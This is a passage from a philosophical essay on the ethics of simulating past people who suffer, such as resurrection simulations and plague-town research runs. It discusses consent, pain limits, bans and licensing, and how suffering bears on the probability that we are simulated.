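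Turchin also appeals to the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who believed that we owe it to our fathers to bring them back. A father brought back alone would be lonely and would owe the same to his own parents, so the duty extends back through the generations until it covers everyone. But the simulators would know less about each earlier generation. Eventually they would be re-creating a man from a page of notes and inventing the face of the mother he misses. His longing for her could hardly justify simulating her hardships.

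The afterlife also comes after the pain, and nobody in the simulation could make the simulators provide it. Tipler expects them to do so because kindness will take almost none of their resources by then. The simulators also could not repair every injury at once. Tipler thinks instantly giving sight to a man blind from birth would change his personality so much that he would no longer be the same man, so he would have to learn to see gradually. A woman whose character had formed around decades of fear might also need a long time to recover, and would go on suffering while she did.

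### Copying people out of their pain

Turchin has another proposal, meant to relieve suffering that has already happened. He once heard screams in the night from a burning apartment, where a girl was trapped behind barred windows. In *Back to the Future*, he asks whether anything could still be done for people like her.

His answer relies on indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of several identical observers you are. If someone makes 100 copies of you and shuts each one in a box, and 99 of the boxes are red on the outside and one is green, each copy should wake up 99% confident that its box is red. Turchin applies this reasoning to the next moment of a person's life. He assumes that a future moment is yours if it contains the right memories, wherever it happens and whatever caused it. If a benevolent AI creates 1,000 minds that remember the girl's last second in the fire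 but feel no more pain, she has 1,001 next moments. The fire continues in only one of them, so she should be about 99.9% confident of finding herself safe. Turchin says even one rescued copy at each step would be enough, because after ten steps her chance of still being in the fire would be 1 in 1,024.

The AI would not know who had suffered or when, so it would have to do this for every possible sufferer. Turchin imagines AIs in many universes sharing the work.

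In Turchin's original forum post, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, the AI began by copying the moment of agony itself 1,000 times. Commenters objected that this would create a huge amount of new suffering. Turchin later agreed and changed the proposal so that the AI copies only the moment after the pain.

The main objection to both versions is that, as one commenter put it, "the person who experienced suffering still experienced suffering." However many copies wake up safe, the girl's next second in the fire still happens, and somebody feels it. Turchin grants that his method cannot reduce the number of moments of suffering, but argues that it gives each sufferer a way out. On his assumptions, it does change what the girl should expect, but anyone who cares about the pain itself has no reason to prefer the 1,000 rescued copies to 1,000 other happy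 people.

The revised version weakens the case for simulating painful histories. Turchin regards curing past suffering and resurrecting the dead as the same procedure, which in this version starts with a mind that remembers agony but feels none. If simulators can create such a mind directly, they don't have to re-create the agony.

### Whether the dead would have agreed

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would have wanted it. Simulators would have to work out what the dead would have wanted, but very few people have said whether they would live their lives again in exchange for an afterlife.

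Turchin would replace people who had asked not to be simulated with shadow people. But he also argues that someone who refuses because she fears an evil AI only makes it more likely that an evil AI will be the one to re-create her, since it will ignore her wishes. He concludes that simulators should probably not take such a refusal literally. They could then overrule the people who had thought hardest about the danger. If a person had killed herself, Turchin would consider splitting her mind into a part that wants to live and a part that wants to die, and switching off the part that wants to die, which would override her decision.

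The dead might also object to the loss of privacy. Simulators who rebuilt a woman's mind could read every thought she had kept to herself. If they guessed wrong, they might give the simulated woman a memory of betraying a friend the real woman never betrayed.

Museums already face a milder version of these questions. In *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*, Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) ask whether it is permissible to make AI duplicates of Holocaust survivors that answer visitors' questions in the survivor's voice. They worry that a duplicate could misrepresent a survivor's beliefs, attribute to her things she never said, or mislead the people who talk to it. They do not hold that these duplicates are conscious, so their concern is not that one might suffer.

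They use a test proposed by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm. A duplicate of someone is permissible if all of these conditions hold:

- The person has given informed consent to its creation and continued use.
- It has at least some positive value.
- People who deal with it know what it is.
- Its makers take appropriate steps to limit harm.
- The situation does not require the real person.

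Kozlovski and Makhortykh think duplicates of survivors could probably meet the conditions on value, openness and the real person's presence, but that the conditions on consent and harm are much harder to meet. Elderly survivors may struggle to understand the technology, and nobody can predict everything a duplicate will say. It is also unclear whether relatives or archives may consent on behalf of the dead.

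A resurrection simulation would do worse, because hardly any of the dead have consented, the simulated people would not know that they were simulated until after they had died, and suffering is part of the method. It would also fail the last condition unless it brought back the real person, since that is its whole purpose.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh discuss Eva Kor, whom the Nazis deported to Auschwitz as a child, where Josef Mengele experimented on her and her twin sister. In 1995 she publicly forgave all Nazis in her own name, which other survivors found controversial. AI systems tend to reproduce what is common in their training data, so they could easily leave out a view as unusual as hers. The problem is worse for victims who left no testimony, because their duplicates, like Turchin's typical villagers, would have to draw on what other people said.

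In 2016 Kor gave an interview for an interactive museum project, and visitors can still ask her recorded likeness questions. She agreed to tell people what had happened to her, but nobody could infer from that that she would have agreed to go through it again so that simulators could recover her mind, whatever they offered her afterwards.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that consent may matter less as the centuries pass, since the idea of needing Julius Caesar's permission is almost comical. That is plausible for a talking likeness of Caesar, which cannot be hurt. But a simulation that really brought Caesar back by rerunning his life might include his assassination, and the stabbing would hurt him as much as it did the first time, even though two thousand years had passed.

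Turchin encourages people alive today to preserve their DNA, record their lives on video and take psychological tests so that a future AI can rebuild them. They could also say in advance how much pain they would accept for a more accurate copy. But the more complete their records were, the less of their lives anyone would have to simulate. Most people whose lives would have to be simulated in full died long before anyone could have asked them.

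## Limits on such simulations and whether they could hold

Most reasons for re-creating the past would still apply if the simulation were somewhat less accurate. A simulator could therefore spare the simulated people the worst suffering, and a government could require her to. How much this would help depends partly on facts about consciousness that nobody knows yet, and partly on whether anyone could enforce the rules against people who didn't care.

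### Predicting people without creating them

The safest simulation contains no minds. Pearce suggests on HedWeb that we model people's behaviour as we model the weather, and this already works for some questions. An epidemiologist can simulate an epidemic in a town of 5,000 without creating anyone who could suffer, by calculating how three numbers change each day: how many people could still catch the disease, how many have it, and how many have recovered or died. If each sick person would infect two others in a town where nobody was immune, the number of sick people rises until half the town has caught the disease, and then falls.

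But the calculation can't show whether the townspeople would obey an order to shut the gates. The epidemiologist has to assume how they would behave, which may be what a historian wants to find out.

Iain M. Banks's science fiction novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) calls this difficulty the Simming Problem. The artificial minds that run a civilization called the Culture often want to predict how another society will react to their actions. Shortcuts are good enough for most of these forecasts, but the hardest ones require simulating individuals in so much detail that they are thinking beings. The forecasters would be creating people to see what happened to them, and would kill them by switching the simulation off. The novel is only an illustration, but Arbital's entry on mind crime warns seriously of the same danger.

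How often a simulator would face this problem depends on the question she is studying. An insurer can predict fairly well how many of a million customers will die next year without knowing what any of them think, because errors about individuals largely cancel out. But an error about one mayor matters if his decision changes what happens to a whole town. A careful simulator could start with a model that contained no minds, check it against towns whose records survive, and add detail only where it failed, so she might need to simulate only a handful of minds.

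### Stand-ins for the victims

When a simulation needs individuals, the simulator could give the worst roles to shadow people, who would have no conscious experience. This would spare whoever would otherwise have starved or burned, and the simulation would lose almost no accuracy if the shadow people behaved convincingly enough. But Bostrom doubts that anything could behave just like a human being and feel nothing.

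Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative proposals, suggest a way around this doubt that doesn't require a stand-in to be unconscious. They think a digital actor whose own life was going well could permissibly play a character in pain or grief, as human actors do. The actor would have feelings but wouldn't feel the character's pain or grief.

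They also warn about method acting. To play a starving woman convincingly, the actor might build a model of her so detailed that the model itself suffers, even though the actor feels no discomfort. The risk probably grows with the difficulty of the part. A stand-in might have to improvise for years in front of the character's own husband, whereas a human actor speaks written lines for two hours to an audience that wants to believe him.

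The simulator also has to know whom to replace. If people act from their own psychology, she can't tell in advance who will catch the plague, but she could move each victim somewhere pleasant at the first symptom and put a stand-in in their place. The stand-in would have to play the victim for only a few days, while the character is too feverish to say much. She wouldn't learn what the victim would have thought while dying, but she could still study how the death affected the town. When the research ends, she could reunite the victims with their families.

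Bostrom and Shulman note that people might object, on grounds of dignity or symbolism, to the appearance of cruelty even if nobody feels it. This objection seems weak in the case of a plague, but it is stronger if a conscious man beats an actor he believes to be his daughter, because as far as he knows, he has chosen to beat her.

### Turning down the pain

A simulator could instead keep everyone in the simulation but reduce their pain. Shulman and Bostrom think designed minds could do without the painful parts of human life. They suggest that evolution may have made our pains more intense, second for second, than our pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. They also mention Pearce's idea that people could live on "gradients of bliss". A burn would then make a woman much less happy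 without making her unhappy, and she would presumably still pull her hand away.

Raising the whole scale might preserve simple reactions like this one but change much of what historians study. A woman who was still fairly happy after burying three children might not go on a pilgrimage or join the crowds who whipped themselves in public to end God's anger.

A ceiling on pain would probably reduce a simulation's accuracy less than some other limits would. Someone with an abscess under a tooth already does everything she can to stop the pain, so doubling it would hardly change her behaviour. If this holds generally, a simulator could cap pain at some level and still see much the same history. The cap would spare people their worst moments, but not the hunger and grief that make up most of the suffering.

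Engineers would struggle to check whether any of this had worked, because the better a change preserves behaviour, the less they can learn from behaviour about whether the pain has gone down. A woman who screams as loudly as before might feel half as much pain, or exactly as much. The engineers would need a reliable theory of consciousness, and even then they could make mistakes. Saad, in a report published by the Sentience Institute, warns that a superintelligent AI running simulations might mistake bad experiences for good ones, or misplace the neutral point between them. He notes that a flipped sign once caused OpenAI to accidentally train its language model GPT-2 to produce negative text while the developers were asleep.

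### Memories of suffering that never happened

Bostrom raises the far-fetched possibility that simulators could skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of what they would have felt. The suffering people remember might then never have happened, though he adds that you can seriously entertain this explanation only when you aren't suffering yourself.

Skipping one man's week of fever leaves a gap in other people's lives, because his wife nursed him through it. The simulator would have to replace him with a stand-in or skip the week for the whole town. If she skipped it for everyone, she would have to work out who had died and who had run away without simulating any of it, which is the Simming Problem again. She would also have to make thousands of survivors' memories agree. To make a woman remember a whole night beside her dying child, the simulator might have to compute much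 of what that night would have been like.

The method works best for a historian interested in what happened afterwards. If she were studying how the loss of so many workers affected wages, she could start the simulation in 1351, with too few people to work the fields and survivors who remembered the plague. Nobody would have to die of plague for her research, but the survivors would be mourning people who had never existed.

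### Undoing it afterwards

Gualeni thinks that creators who edited out suffering after collecting their information could make people "unexperience" it. But he concludes that if a computer generated the simulation all at once, as a timeless object, editing it would only create a different simulation and leave the experiences in the first one unchanged.

The second conclusion seems right for both kinds of simulation, since rewinding a simulated famine does not undo the hunger either. Someone who knew she faced an hour of agony, followed by complete forgetting, would still have good reason to dread the hour. This counts against a reply Gualeni might make, that what matters is a person's life as it finally stands, with the suffering gone from its timeline.

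Editing can spare people the later effects of pain, such as nightmares, a crippled hand or years of mourning. The historian loses no accuracy, because she has already watched the unedited version. This makes editing tempting to a simulator who wants to feel that she has done no harm, but it is a poor substitute for preventing the pain, which people have already felt.

### Volunteers

Dainton's holidaymaker freely chooses to spend two days in a simulation of the Napoleonic Wars without remembering who he is. A simulated plague town populated only by such volunteers would contain real fear and pain, but everyone who suffered would have agreed to it. It could also be accurate, because volunteers with replaced memories and personalities might act just as medieval people would.

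Finding enough volunteers would be difficult. Simulating a town of 5,000 requires 5,000 of them, and many of the town's inhabitants were children, who can't consent. An adult could take a child's place only if the simulator reduced the adult's mind to a child's, and then it is doubtful that the person who suffers is the one who agreed.

A simulator short of volunteers could copy one very willing mind 5,000 times. Bostrom and Shulman foresee a similar problem in the labour market, where an unusually compliant individual might copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They conclude that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, even those as capable as a human adult. They would also try to avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created.

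One of their safeguards against harmful changes to a mind could also help volunteers. An earlier saved state of the mind would review the effects of a change and approve or veto it. A volunteer who has forgotten her real life can't ask to leave, but her saved self could watch what was happening to her and ask on her behalf.

### Whether a ban could work

A conscientious simulator might adopt these limits voluntarily. Bostrom points out that moral disapproval is not enough to stop everyone else, and that a civilization also needs a social structure that can enforce a ban.

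Enforcement could be difficult, judging by his own figures. His estimates for a single brain imply that simulating a town of 5,000 people through a year of plague would take roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ operations. He cites Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second. If an instruction does about as much work as an operation, that computer could run the simulation in between four hours and six months.

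Saad is pessimistic about bans. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided technological progress does not halt in the next century. If they do, he sees only about a 5% chance that humans will prevent their widespread use by universally enforcing a ban. He thinks it three times as likely that we would lose control to artificial agents who chose not to run them. These are one philosopher's rough judgements and are not derived from data. He also sees a 40% chance that people would run such simulations on a large scale without believing that anyone inside was conscious. A law against knowingly creating victims would not cover those people, so the law would also have to require them to check for consciousness.

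Saad also imagines a future in which a ban fails. Some countries forbid using emulated human brains as workers, partly for ethical reasons. Investment moves to the countries that allow it, the ban becomes expensive, and opposition fades until emulations do most of the work nearly everywhere. The same could happen with ancestor simulations if they became profitable.

A ban doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. Laws against murder save lives although people still commit murders, and a ban that prevented nine out of ten simulated plague towns would prevent about nine-tenths of their suffering. Near-perfect enforcement matters for the separate question of whether simulated people will outnumber everyone else.

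That question is behind Dainton's self-interested argument for a ban. Future generations will know the simulation argument. They may realize that unless they restrict simulations tightly, none of them will be able to rule out that their own lives are simulated. So they might ban simulations for their own peace of mind, even if they cared nothing for the people inside. (Preston Greene adds another selfish motive, the risk that our own simulators would switch us off.)

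Dainton doubts that this would work, for three reasons:

- The public will want ever more lifelike simulations for recreation, and powerful companies will want to sell them.
- Most people won't take the simulation argument seriously until they have tried an immersive trip themselves, and by then billions of simulations will already have run.
- A ban would have to last indefinitely, and nobody could be sure that later generations would keep it.

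These are good reasons to expect a ban of Dainton's kind to fail, but they are weaker objections to a ban meant to prevent suffering. Such a ban could allow most recreational uses, including voluntary trips and games with unconscious characters. Even after a billion simulations had been run, preventing the next one would spare the people in it. If a later generation repealed the ban, it would still have prevented suffering while it was in force.

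A ban motivated by self-interest would also cover the wrong simulations. People in the twenty-second century would worry about simulations of their own century, including painless ones. A simulation of 1348 would give them little reason to doubt that their own lives were real, however horrible it was for the people in it.

Dainton's third reason might be weaker if a civilization could make its laws permanent. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that advanced AI could enforce treaties and constitutions indefinitely, because exact copies of a mind committed to enforcing them could keep replacing one another. They observe that the same technology could preserve a tyranny, and warn against making too many permanent choices early. A permanent ban on simulated suffering would also rule out any research that required it, even research that could prevent a much greater disaster.

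Jenkins's prediction that a future society will overcome any legal obstacles could easily come true if lawmakers acted only after the simulations existed. Saad thinks safety rules for research simulations will become harder to pass as more people in power come to depend on the technology, which is a reason to start early. As of 2023, he found minimal regulation of the use of simulations.

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. Under his proposal, governments could end the moratorium sooner, extend it or replace it with more precise rules in response to new evidence. It would stop ancestor simulations long before anyone could build one, and before an industry existed to defend them. But it would also block some of the research that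 could show which simulations are harmless, and people who believed their machines felt nothing would not think it applied to them.

In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from recognizing an AI system as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and would also declare all AI systems nonsentient. Its definition of AI appears broad enough to include a simulated human brain. Denying simulated people legal personhood wouldn't necessarily leave them unprotected, since cruelty laws protect animals that aren't legal persons. Declaring them nonsentient is worse, because it removes the reason for such laws.

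### Licences and inspections

A government could also allow some simulations and control who runs them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely limit this, perhaps by making would-be parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or by issuing a fixed number of permits. They use the comparison to defend limits on how fast digital minds may reproduce, but it applies just as well to simulators. A bond would cover the case where a simulator creates a town and then can't afford to keep it running.

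Licences cannot be enforced without inspections. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers, because someone could otherwise create, imprison and torture such minds without anybody noticing. They compare this oversight to child protection services. To protect the owner's privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that had full access to the computer, reported only whether it had found a crime, and then discarded its memories of the visit. Everyone could read the inspector's source code beforehand.

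Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that encryption may make some things easier to hide. If computers were the size of a sugar cube, inspectors might also struggle to find them, though their power supply and cooling could reveal them. An advanced AI could create and abuse people within its own thoughts, which would be the hardest place to inspect. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law may have to apply even there.

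Many people would find such inspections intrusive. How much intrusion is justified depends on how likely there are to be victims. A government that searched every computer today would find none of the simulated towns discussed here, so it would make more sense to begin with the few machines powerful enough to run one.

### A historian applies to simulate one plague town

Suppose a licensing system exists, and a historian wants to know whether shutting town gates in 1348 saved lives. She applies to simulate a town of 5,000 people for one year, twenty times, with the gates shut in half of the runs. Every run would start from the same saved state and simulate every brain synapse by synapse. She expects the plague to kill two people in five, or 2,000 per run and 40,000 in total.

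The reviewers would need answers to questions like these:

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Would the townspeople be conscious? | No existing test. The reviewers should assume that they would be, since she plans to simulate whole brains in detail. |
| Could a model without minds answer her question? | A trial on towns whose burial records survive. If the model predicts the deaths well, she doesn't need people. |
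| Would an invented town tell her anything about a real one? | A list, written in advance, of results that would change her mind, and proof that they don't depend on details she made up. |
| How many runs does she need? | A calculation of the smallest number that could show a difference, with a rule for stopping early. |
| Does anyone have to feel the illness? | A demonstration that she can move people out at the first symptom and replace them with stand-ins who don't suffer. |
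| Who speaks for the townspeople? | The appointment of someone independent who can see everything and pause the simulation. |
| What happens if nobody is watching? | A surprise test in which the reviewers disconnect the monitors and check that the simulation pauses itself. |
| Where will the people live afterwards? | A bond, paid before the first run. |
| Could someone steal a copy? | An attempted break-in by outside security experts. |
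| Would the reviewers allow this with people outside a computer? | The rules that already govern experiments on human beings. |

The question about unwatched simulations comes from Gualeni, who imagines creators disabling their monitoring software by mistake or losing access to part of a supercomputer. An automatic pause would protect the townspeople without killing them, as long as someone eventually resumed the simulation. The question about theft matters because a thief could run the plague year as often as he liked, and Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating software that contains a mind can amount to kidnapping.

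The bond would probably be larger than the applicant expected. Giving each person another fifty years of life after the research would take fifty times as much computation as the experiment itself. If she rescued everyone who fell ill, twenty runs would leave her responsible for 100,000 people. The cost would give her a strong reason to ask for fewer runs.

The application, as she submitted it, fails on the last question in the table. Bostrom and Shulman allow that some limited harms to simulated people might be justified if it would be permissible to treat humans or animals similarly in analogous circumstances. But no ethics committee would let a historian infect a town to learn about its gates. Bostrom and Shulman add that such exceptions may be even harder to justify for digital minds, since it may be easier to design them to serve the purpose without suffering.

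She could apply again with a plan to move people out as soon as they fell ill. That would prevent most of the physical agony and all of the deaths, if her stand-ins worked. The remaining townspeople would still spend months terrified and in mourning because of something she had staged. Committees sometimes allow researchers to deceive their subjects, but they expect the deception to be mild and the researchers to explain it soon afterwards. The reviewers might reasonably accept this second plan if a current disease threatened millions and no gentler method could show how to stop it, but a question about 1348 is not important enough to justify it.

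They should give her a licence for the model without minds. It can estimate how many people would have died with the gates open or shut, given an assumption about how many obeyed the order. If the result turned out to depend on whether the gatekeepers took bribes, she could recruit a dozen adult volunteers to forget who they were and guard a simulated gate for a week. Their saved selves would watch, and well-paid actors would play the crowd outside.

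## What the suffering around us says about whether we are simulated

A ban that stopped nine out of ten painful simulations might barely change the chance that we are living in one. That chance depends on how many simulated people there are for each person who isn't simulated. If there would be 100,000 without the ban, there would still be 10,000 with it. So even if most advanced civilizations were too kind to make a world like ours, we couldn't conclude from that alone that we are probably not simulated.

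### How much abstention it would take

Bostrom calculates the share of people who are simulated from these quantities:

- fP is the fraction of civilizations at our stage that survive to become posthuman.
- fI is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that run ancestor simulations, or contain individuals who do.
- NI is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those civilizations runs.

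Multiplying them together gives the average number of ancestor simulations per civilization, counting the civilizations that die out or abstain as running none. Suppose an average of H people live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman, and a simulation of its history contains equally many. Then for every H people who are not simulated, there are fP × fI × NI × H who are. H cancels out, so the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

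fP·fI·NI / (fP·fI·NI + 1).

Posthuman civilizations interested in running ancestor simulations would have enough computing power to run an extremely large number of them. The simulation argument therefore leaves three alternatives: almost no civilizations reach a posthuman stage, almost none of those that do are interested in running ancestor simulations, or almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

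Nobody knows the real values. For illustration, suppose that one civilization in ten matures, and that each civilization that runs ancestor simulations runs a million of them.

| Mature civilizations that run simulations | Average number of simulations per civilization | Simulated share of people |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100,000 | 99.999% |
| One in 1,000 | 100 | 99% |
| One in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
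| One in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

If moral progress led 999 of every 1,000 mature civilizations to abstain from running ancestor simulations, the simulated share of people would fall by only about one percentage point. A law that every civilization adopted, but that prevented 999 of every 1,000 simulations, would have the same effect. It would reduce the average number of simulations per civilization that runs them (NI) by the same factor as abstention reduces the fraction of civilizations that run them (fI). Replacing 999 of every 1,000 simulated people with shadow people would also have the same effect, since only conscious people count.

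Abstention matters more if simulators run fewer simulations. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, quotes a more cautious estimate by Chalmers, who supposes that one unsimulated population in ten creates at least a thousand simulated ones about its own size. That makes at least 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. If the ratio is exactly 100, there would be equal numbers of simulated and unsimulated people if 99 out of every 100 populations that would otherwise create simulations abstained. That is still a lot to expect of moral progress, but far less than the table requires.

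### From a share to a probability

Bostrom needs what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the share of people who are simulated to the probability that you are. Under this principle, if you know that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, your confidence that you are simulated should be x, unless you have information that makes your own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated.

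He compares this to carrying a genetic sequence that has no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry it and you have never had your DNA tested, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, even though the carriers all have different minds and lives. He adds that if most people were simulated and everyone bet on whether they were, almost everyone who followed the principle would win.

The principle applies only if you have no evidence favouring either answer, and suffering might be such evidence. Suppose there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, but 99 of them live in painless worlds and one lives in a history like ours. Someone who knew only these numbers should be 99% confident of being simulated. Once she has had a toothache, she can rule out living in a painless world. That leaves one simulated person for each unsimulated one, so her confidence should fall to 50%.

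This works only because most of the simulations in the example are painless. A faithful ancestor simulation contains as many toothaches as the original history, so a toothache can't help anyone tell which of the two she is in. If kind civilizations run no simulations, their restraint already lowers fI. If we then also lowered our confidence that we are simulated because our world contains suffering, we would be counting that restraint twice.

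### Whether suffering counts against being simulated

On HedWeb, Pearce calls the existence of suffering "strong presumptive evidence" that our descendants will never run ancestor simulations with conscious people in them. He expects that within a century or two we will be able to rule out early extinction, because people who have settled other worlds could survive any disaster on Earth. Then either advanced civilizations generally choose not to run such simulations, or we would have to be living in one, and he finds it hard to believe that any advanced being would have made a world like this.

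If posthumans never run conscious simulations, we are living in the original history and suffer because evolution made us able to. If they run vast numbers of faithful copies of the past, we are probably in a copy, and we would see the same suffering. We would expect to see less only if they ran vast numbers of gentler histories. So the suffering around us is good evidence that the universe is not full of gentle simulations, but it doesn't help us tell whether posthumans run faithful simulations or none at all. Pearce rules out faithful ones because he expects posthumans to have too much empathy to run them, and his conclusion can't be more certain than that prediction.

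He allows for exceptions, suggesting that some of our descendants might run such simulations in "low-density branches" of the universe's quantum wave function, meaning possible histories that carry very little weight. On the illustrative numbers, we are more likely than not to be unsimulated only if fewer than one in 100,000 mature civilizations are exceptions.

The traditional problem of evil is how an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could allow so much suffering. Facal applies it to simulators, who would have nearly complete power over their simulation and nearly complete knowledge of it. If we are simulated, they must not care enough to stop our suffering. Facal thinks such indifference is unlikely because developing the technology would require a long history of cooperation, cooperation requires people to treat their partners well, and concern for partners tends to spread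 to outsiders. As evidence, Facal cites the abolition of slavery and torture, the spread of votes for women, and falling rates of death in war. Facal concludes that suffering lowers the probability that we are simulated, but does not say by how much.

Even if concern spreads in this way, the argument works only if it extends to simulated people in almost every civilization, and all the historical evidence comes from one species. Facal considers the objection that a single malevolent person might have made our world, and replies that one person would probably lack the resources to simulate a whole universe. But when discussing the size of our universe, Facal accepts that simulators could leave out distant parts until someone looks at them. With such shortcuts, a single planet-sized computer would be more than enough, and a wealthy individual in a posthuman civilization might well own one.

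Another objection is that simulators might need our suffering, for instance to learn how to prevent a pandemic in their own world. Facal replies that they could have used beings without feelings, and that any such special explanation is less probable than the simple claim that we are not simulated. The first reply works only if beings without feelings would behave as people do, which Bostrom doubts. The second does not account for how many people a rare kind of simulator could create. If only one mature civilization in 1,000 contained a sadist with a powerful computer, each sadist ran a million simulations, and nobody else ran any, then on the illustrative numbers 99% of all people with experiences like ours would be victims of sadists.

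*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of reasoning to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Pearce's. It argues that if benevolent AIs refuse to simulate a painful past, then whoever simulated us is probably indifferent to suffering or evil. The AIs' refusal would make it slightly less likely that we are simulated, perhaps lowering the probability from 99.999% to 99.9%.

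Those percentages depend on how many simulators are assumed to be kind. At 99.999% there are about 100,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one, and at 99.9% there are about 1,000, so in this example refusals by kind simulators prevent 99 out of every 100 simulations. If they prevented all but one in a million, there would be only one simulated person for every ten unsimulated ones, and the probability that we are simulated would fall to about 9%. Turchin and colleagues recognise that the number of remaining simulations matters, since they say that their conclusion holds if simulations run by evil AIs outnumber real worlds. But they give no evidence for the fraction that would remain.

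Even if all our descendants are kind, Turchin and colleagues can still expect exceptions because our simulators could be aliens. A civilization that had never met another might simulate many possible ones to estimate how often civilizations arise and survive, and so might simulate humans without having human ancestors. Pearce could rule this out only if his link between intelligence and empathy held for aliens too. Turchin and colleagues add that if the universe is infinite, many different approaches to simulation will occur somewhere in it. But an infinite universe would presumably also contain infinitely many unsimulated people, and Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that such infinities are hard to compare.

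### When nobody knows how many abstain

In the calculations so far, we have assumed that we know how many civilizations abstain. Since we don't, we have to consider several possible numbers and decide how likely each one is.

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, treats two possibilities as equally likely. Either nobody ever creates simulations with conscious people, because they can't or choose not to, or somebody does. In the first case, we are certainly not simulated. In the second, we almost certainly are, provided there are many simulations. Averaging the two cases gives a probability just under 50% that we are simulated, however many simulations there might be.

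On this approach, moral arguments can greatly change how confident we should be that we are simulated. Persuading most simulators to stop would barely lower that confidence, since it would only reduce a very large number of simulations to a smaller one, but evidence that nobody would run any would lower it a lot. If Pearce convinced someone that there was a 90% chance nobody would run simulations, that person should be only about 10% confident of being simulated.

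The philosopher Teruji Thomas, whose argument Harris explains in *Summary*, thinks we are very probably simulated even if abstention is likely. Thomas first supposes that we are not simulated, and asks how many simulated people we should then expect for each unsimulated one in worlds broadly like twenty-first-century Earth. He proves that the odds that we are simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio if living in such a world is almost all the relevant evidence we have. Suppose that, if we are not simulated, there is a 99% chance that nobody will ever simulate such worlds and a 1% chance of 100,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 1,000 to 1, so the odds that we are simulated are at least 1,000 to 1.

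Under Kipping's method, someone who gave simulations on that scale a 1% chance would be only about 1% confident of being simulated. This differs from Thomas's result because Thomas's 1% is the chance of such simulations assuming that we are not simulated, while Kipping's is the chance before we assume anything about ourselves. Learning that you were unsimulated would reduce Kipping's 1% to about one in ten million, because if such simulations existed, there would be 100,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one.

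If we probably are simulated, as Thomas concludes, the technology and motives we see around us may tell us little about what happens outside the simulation. His approach seems natural because we usually use them to predict what our descendants will do. If he is right despite this problem, Pearce would need near certainty to think it more likely than not that we are unsimulated. He would have to believe that, if we are not simulated, the chance of there being 100,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one is below one in 100,000.

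Callous civilizations might also avoid running simulations, out of fear. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* points out that if we are simulated, any simulation we ran would use our simulators' computing power. The people in ours might then run their own, and so on, until the original computer ran out of capacity or somebody shut us down to prevent that. So a civilization that wants to survive and can't rule out that it is simulated has a reason not to run any. Since this reason doesn't depend on kindness, it could reduce the number of simulations without leaving only those run by callous civilizations.

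However, fear is a weaker reason not to simulate periods before computers. Someone who simulated 1348 and stopped in 1400 would add only one layer to the load, because nobody inside could start another simulation. Callous simulators could reduce their risk by ending every history early, which would kill everyone alive in it. Kind simulators would instead have to move the survivors elsewhere or let history continue until somebody inside built a computer. So even if fear deterred some simulators, those who remained might be more often callous than kind.

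### What kind of simulator would have made our world

Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 mature civilizations are kind. Each of them runs one ancestor simulation, is horrified by the result, and never runs another. The remaining civilization doesn't care and runs a million, so it creates about 99.9% of all simulated people. Nearly everyone in a simulation would therefore have uncaring simulators, even though nearly all simulators are kind.

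Gualeni suggests that kind simulators might have made a world like ours as a first attempt, in a search for knowledge, or as a run they then forgot. These scenarios would produce very different numbers of people.

Each civilization can have only one first simulation. If one civilization in ten matures, and every mature one runs a single simulation and then stops, about 9% of people are simulated. If every mature civilization instead runs a million simulations and removes the suffering from all but one, which it overlooks, about 9% of the people in worlds with suffering are simulated. So if we were confident that all simulators were kind, and that our world, if simulated, was a first attempt or an oversight, we should conclude that we are probably not simulated.

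The search for knowledge could account for many more people. If every mature civilization needed 1,000 painful runs to answer some vital question, 99% of people would be simulated. But Gualeni thinks this explanation works best if the creators lack full control over the simulation, because with complete knowledge and control they would already have all the information it could give them. He finds some comfort in the idea that our suffering might produce useful insights for our creators. But those insights would do little for a child who dies in a famine unless they also helped people in her world.

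Rescuing the dead is another benevolent motive. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a resurrection simulation might need to run only once if done correctly. It would then account for no more people than a first attempt.

If we have uncaring simulators, they are more likely to be indifferent than cruel. In Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, civilizations run virtual hells where billions of conscious inhabitants endure almost constant agony. Dainton uses the novel to introduce his account of suffering in *Natural evil*, but observes that our world is far from the worst conceivable. A sadist with full control would have little reason to include good harvests, anaesthetics or long lives. An indifferent researcher would include them, along with the plagues, because they were part of the history she was studying.

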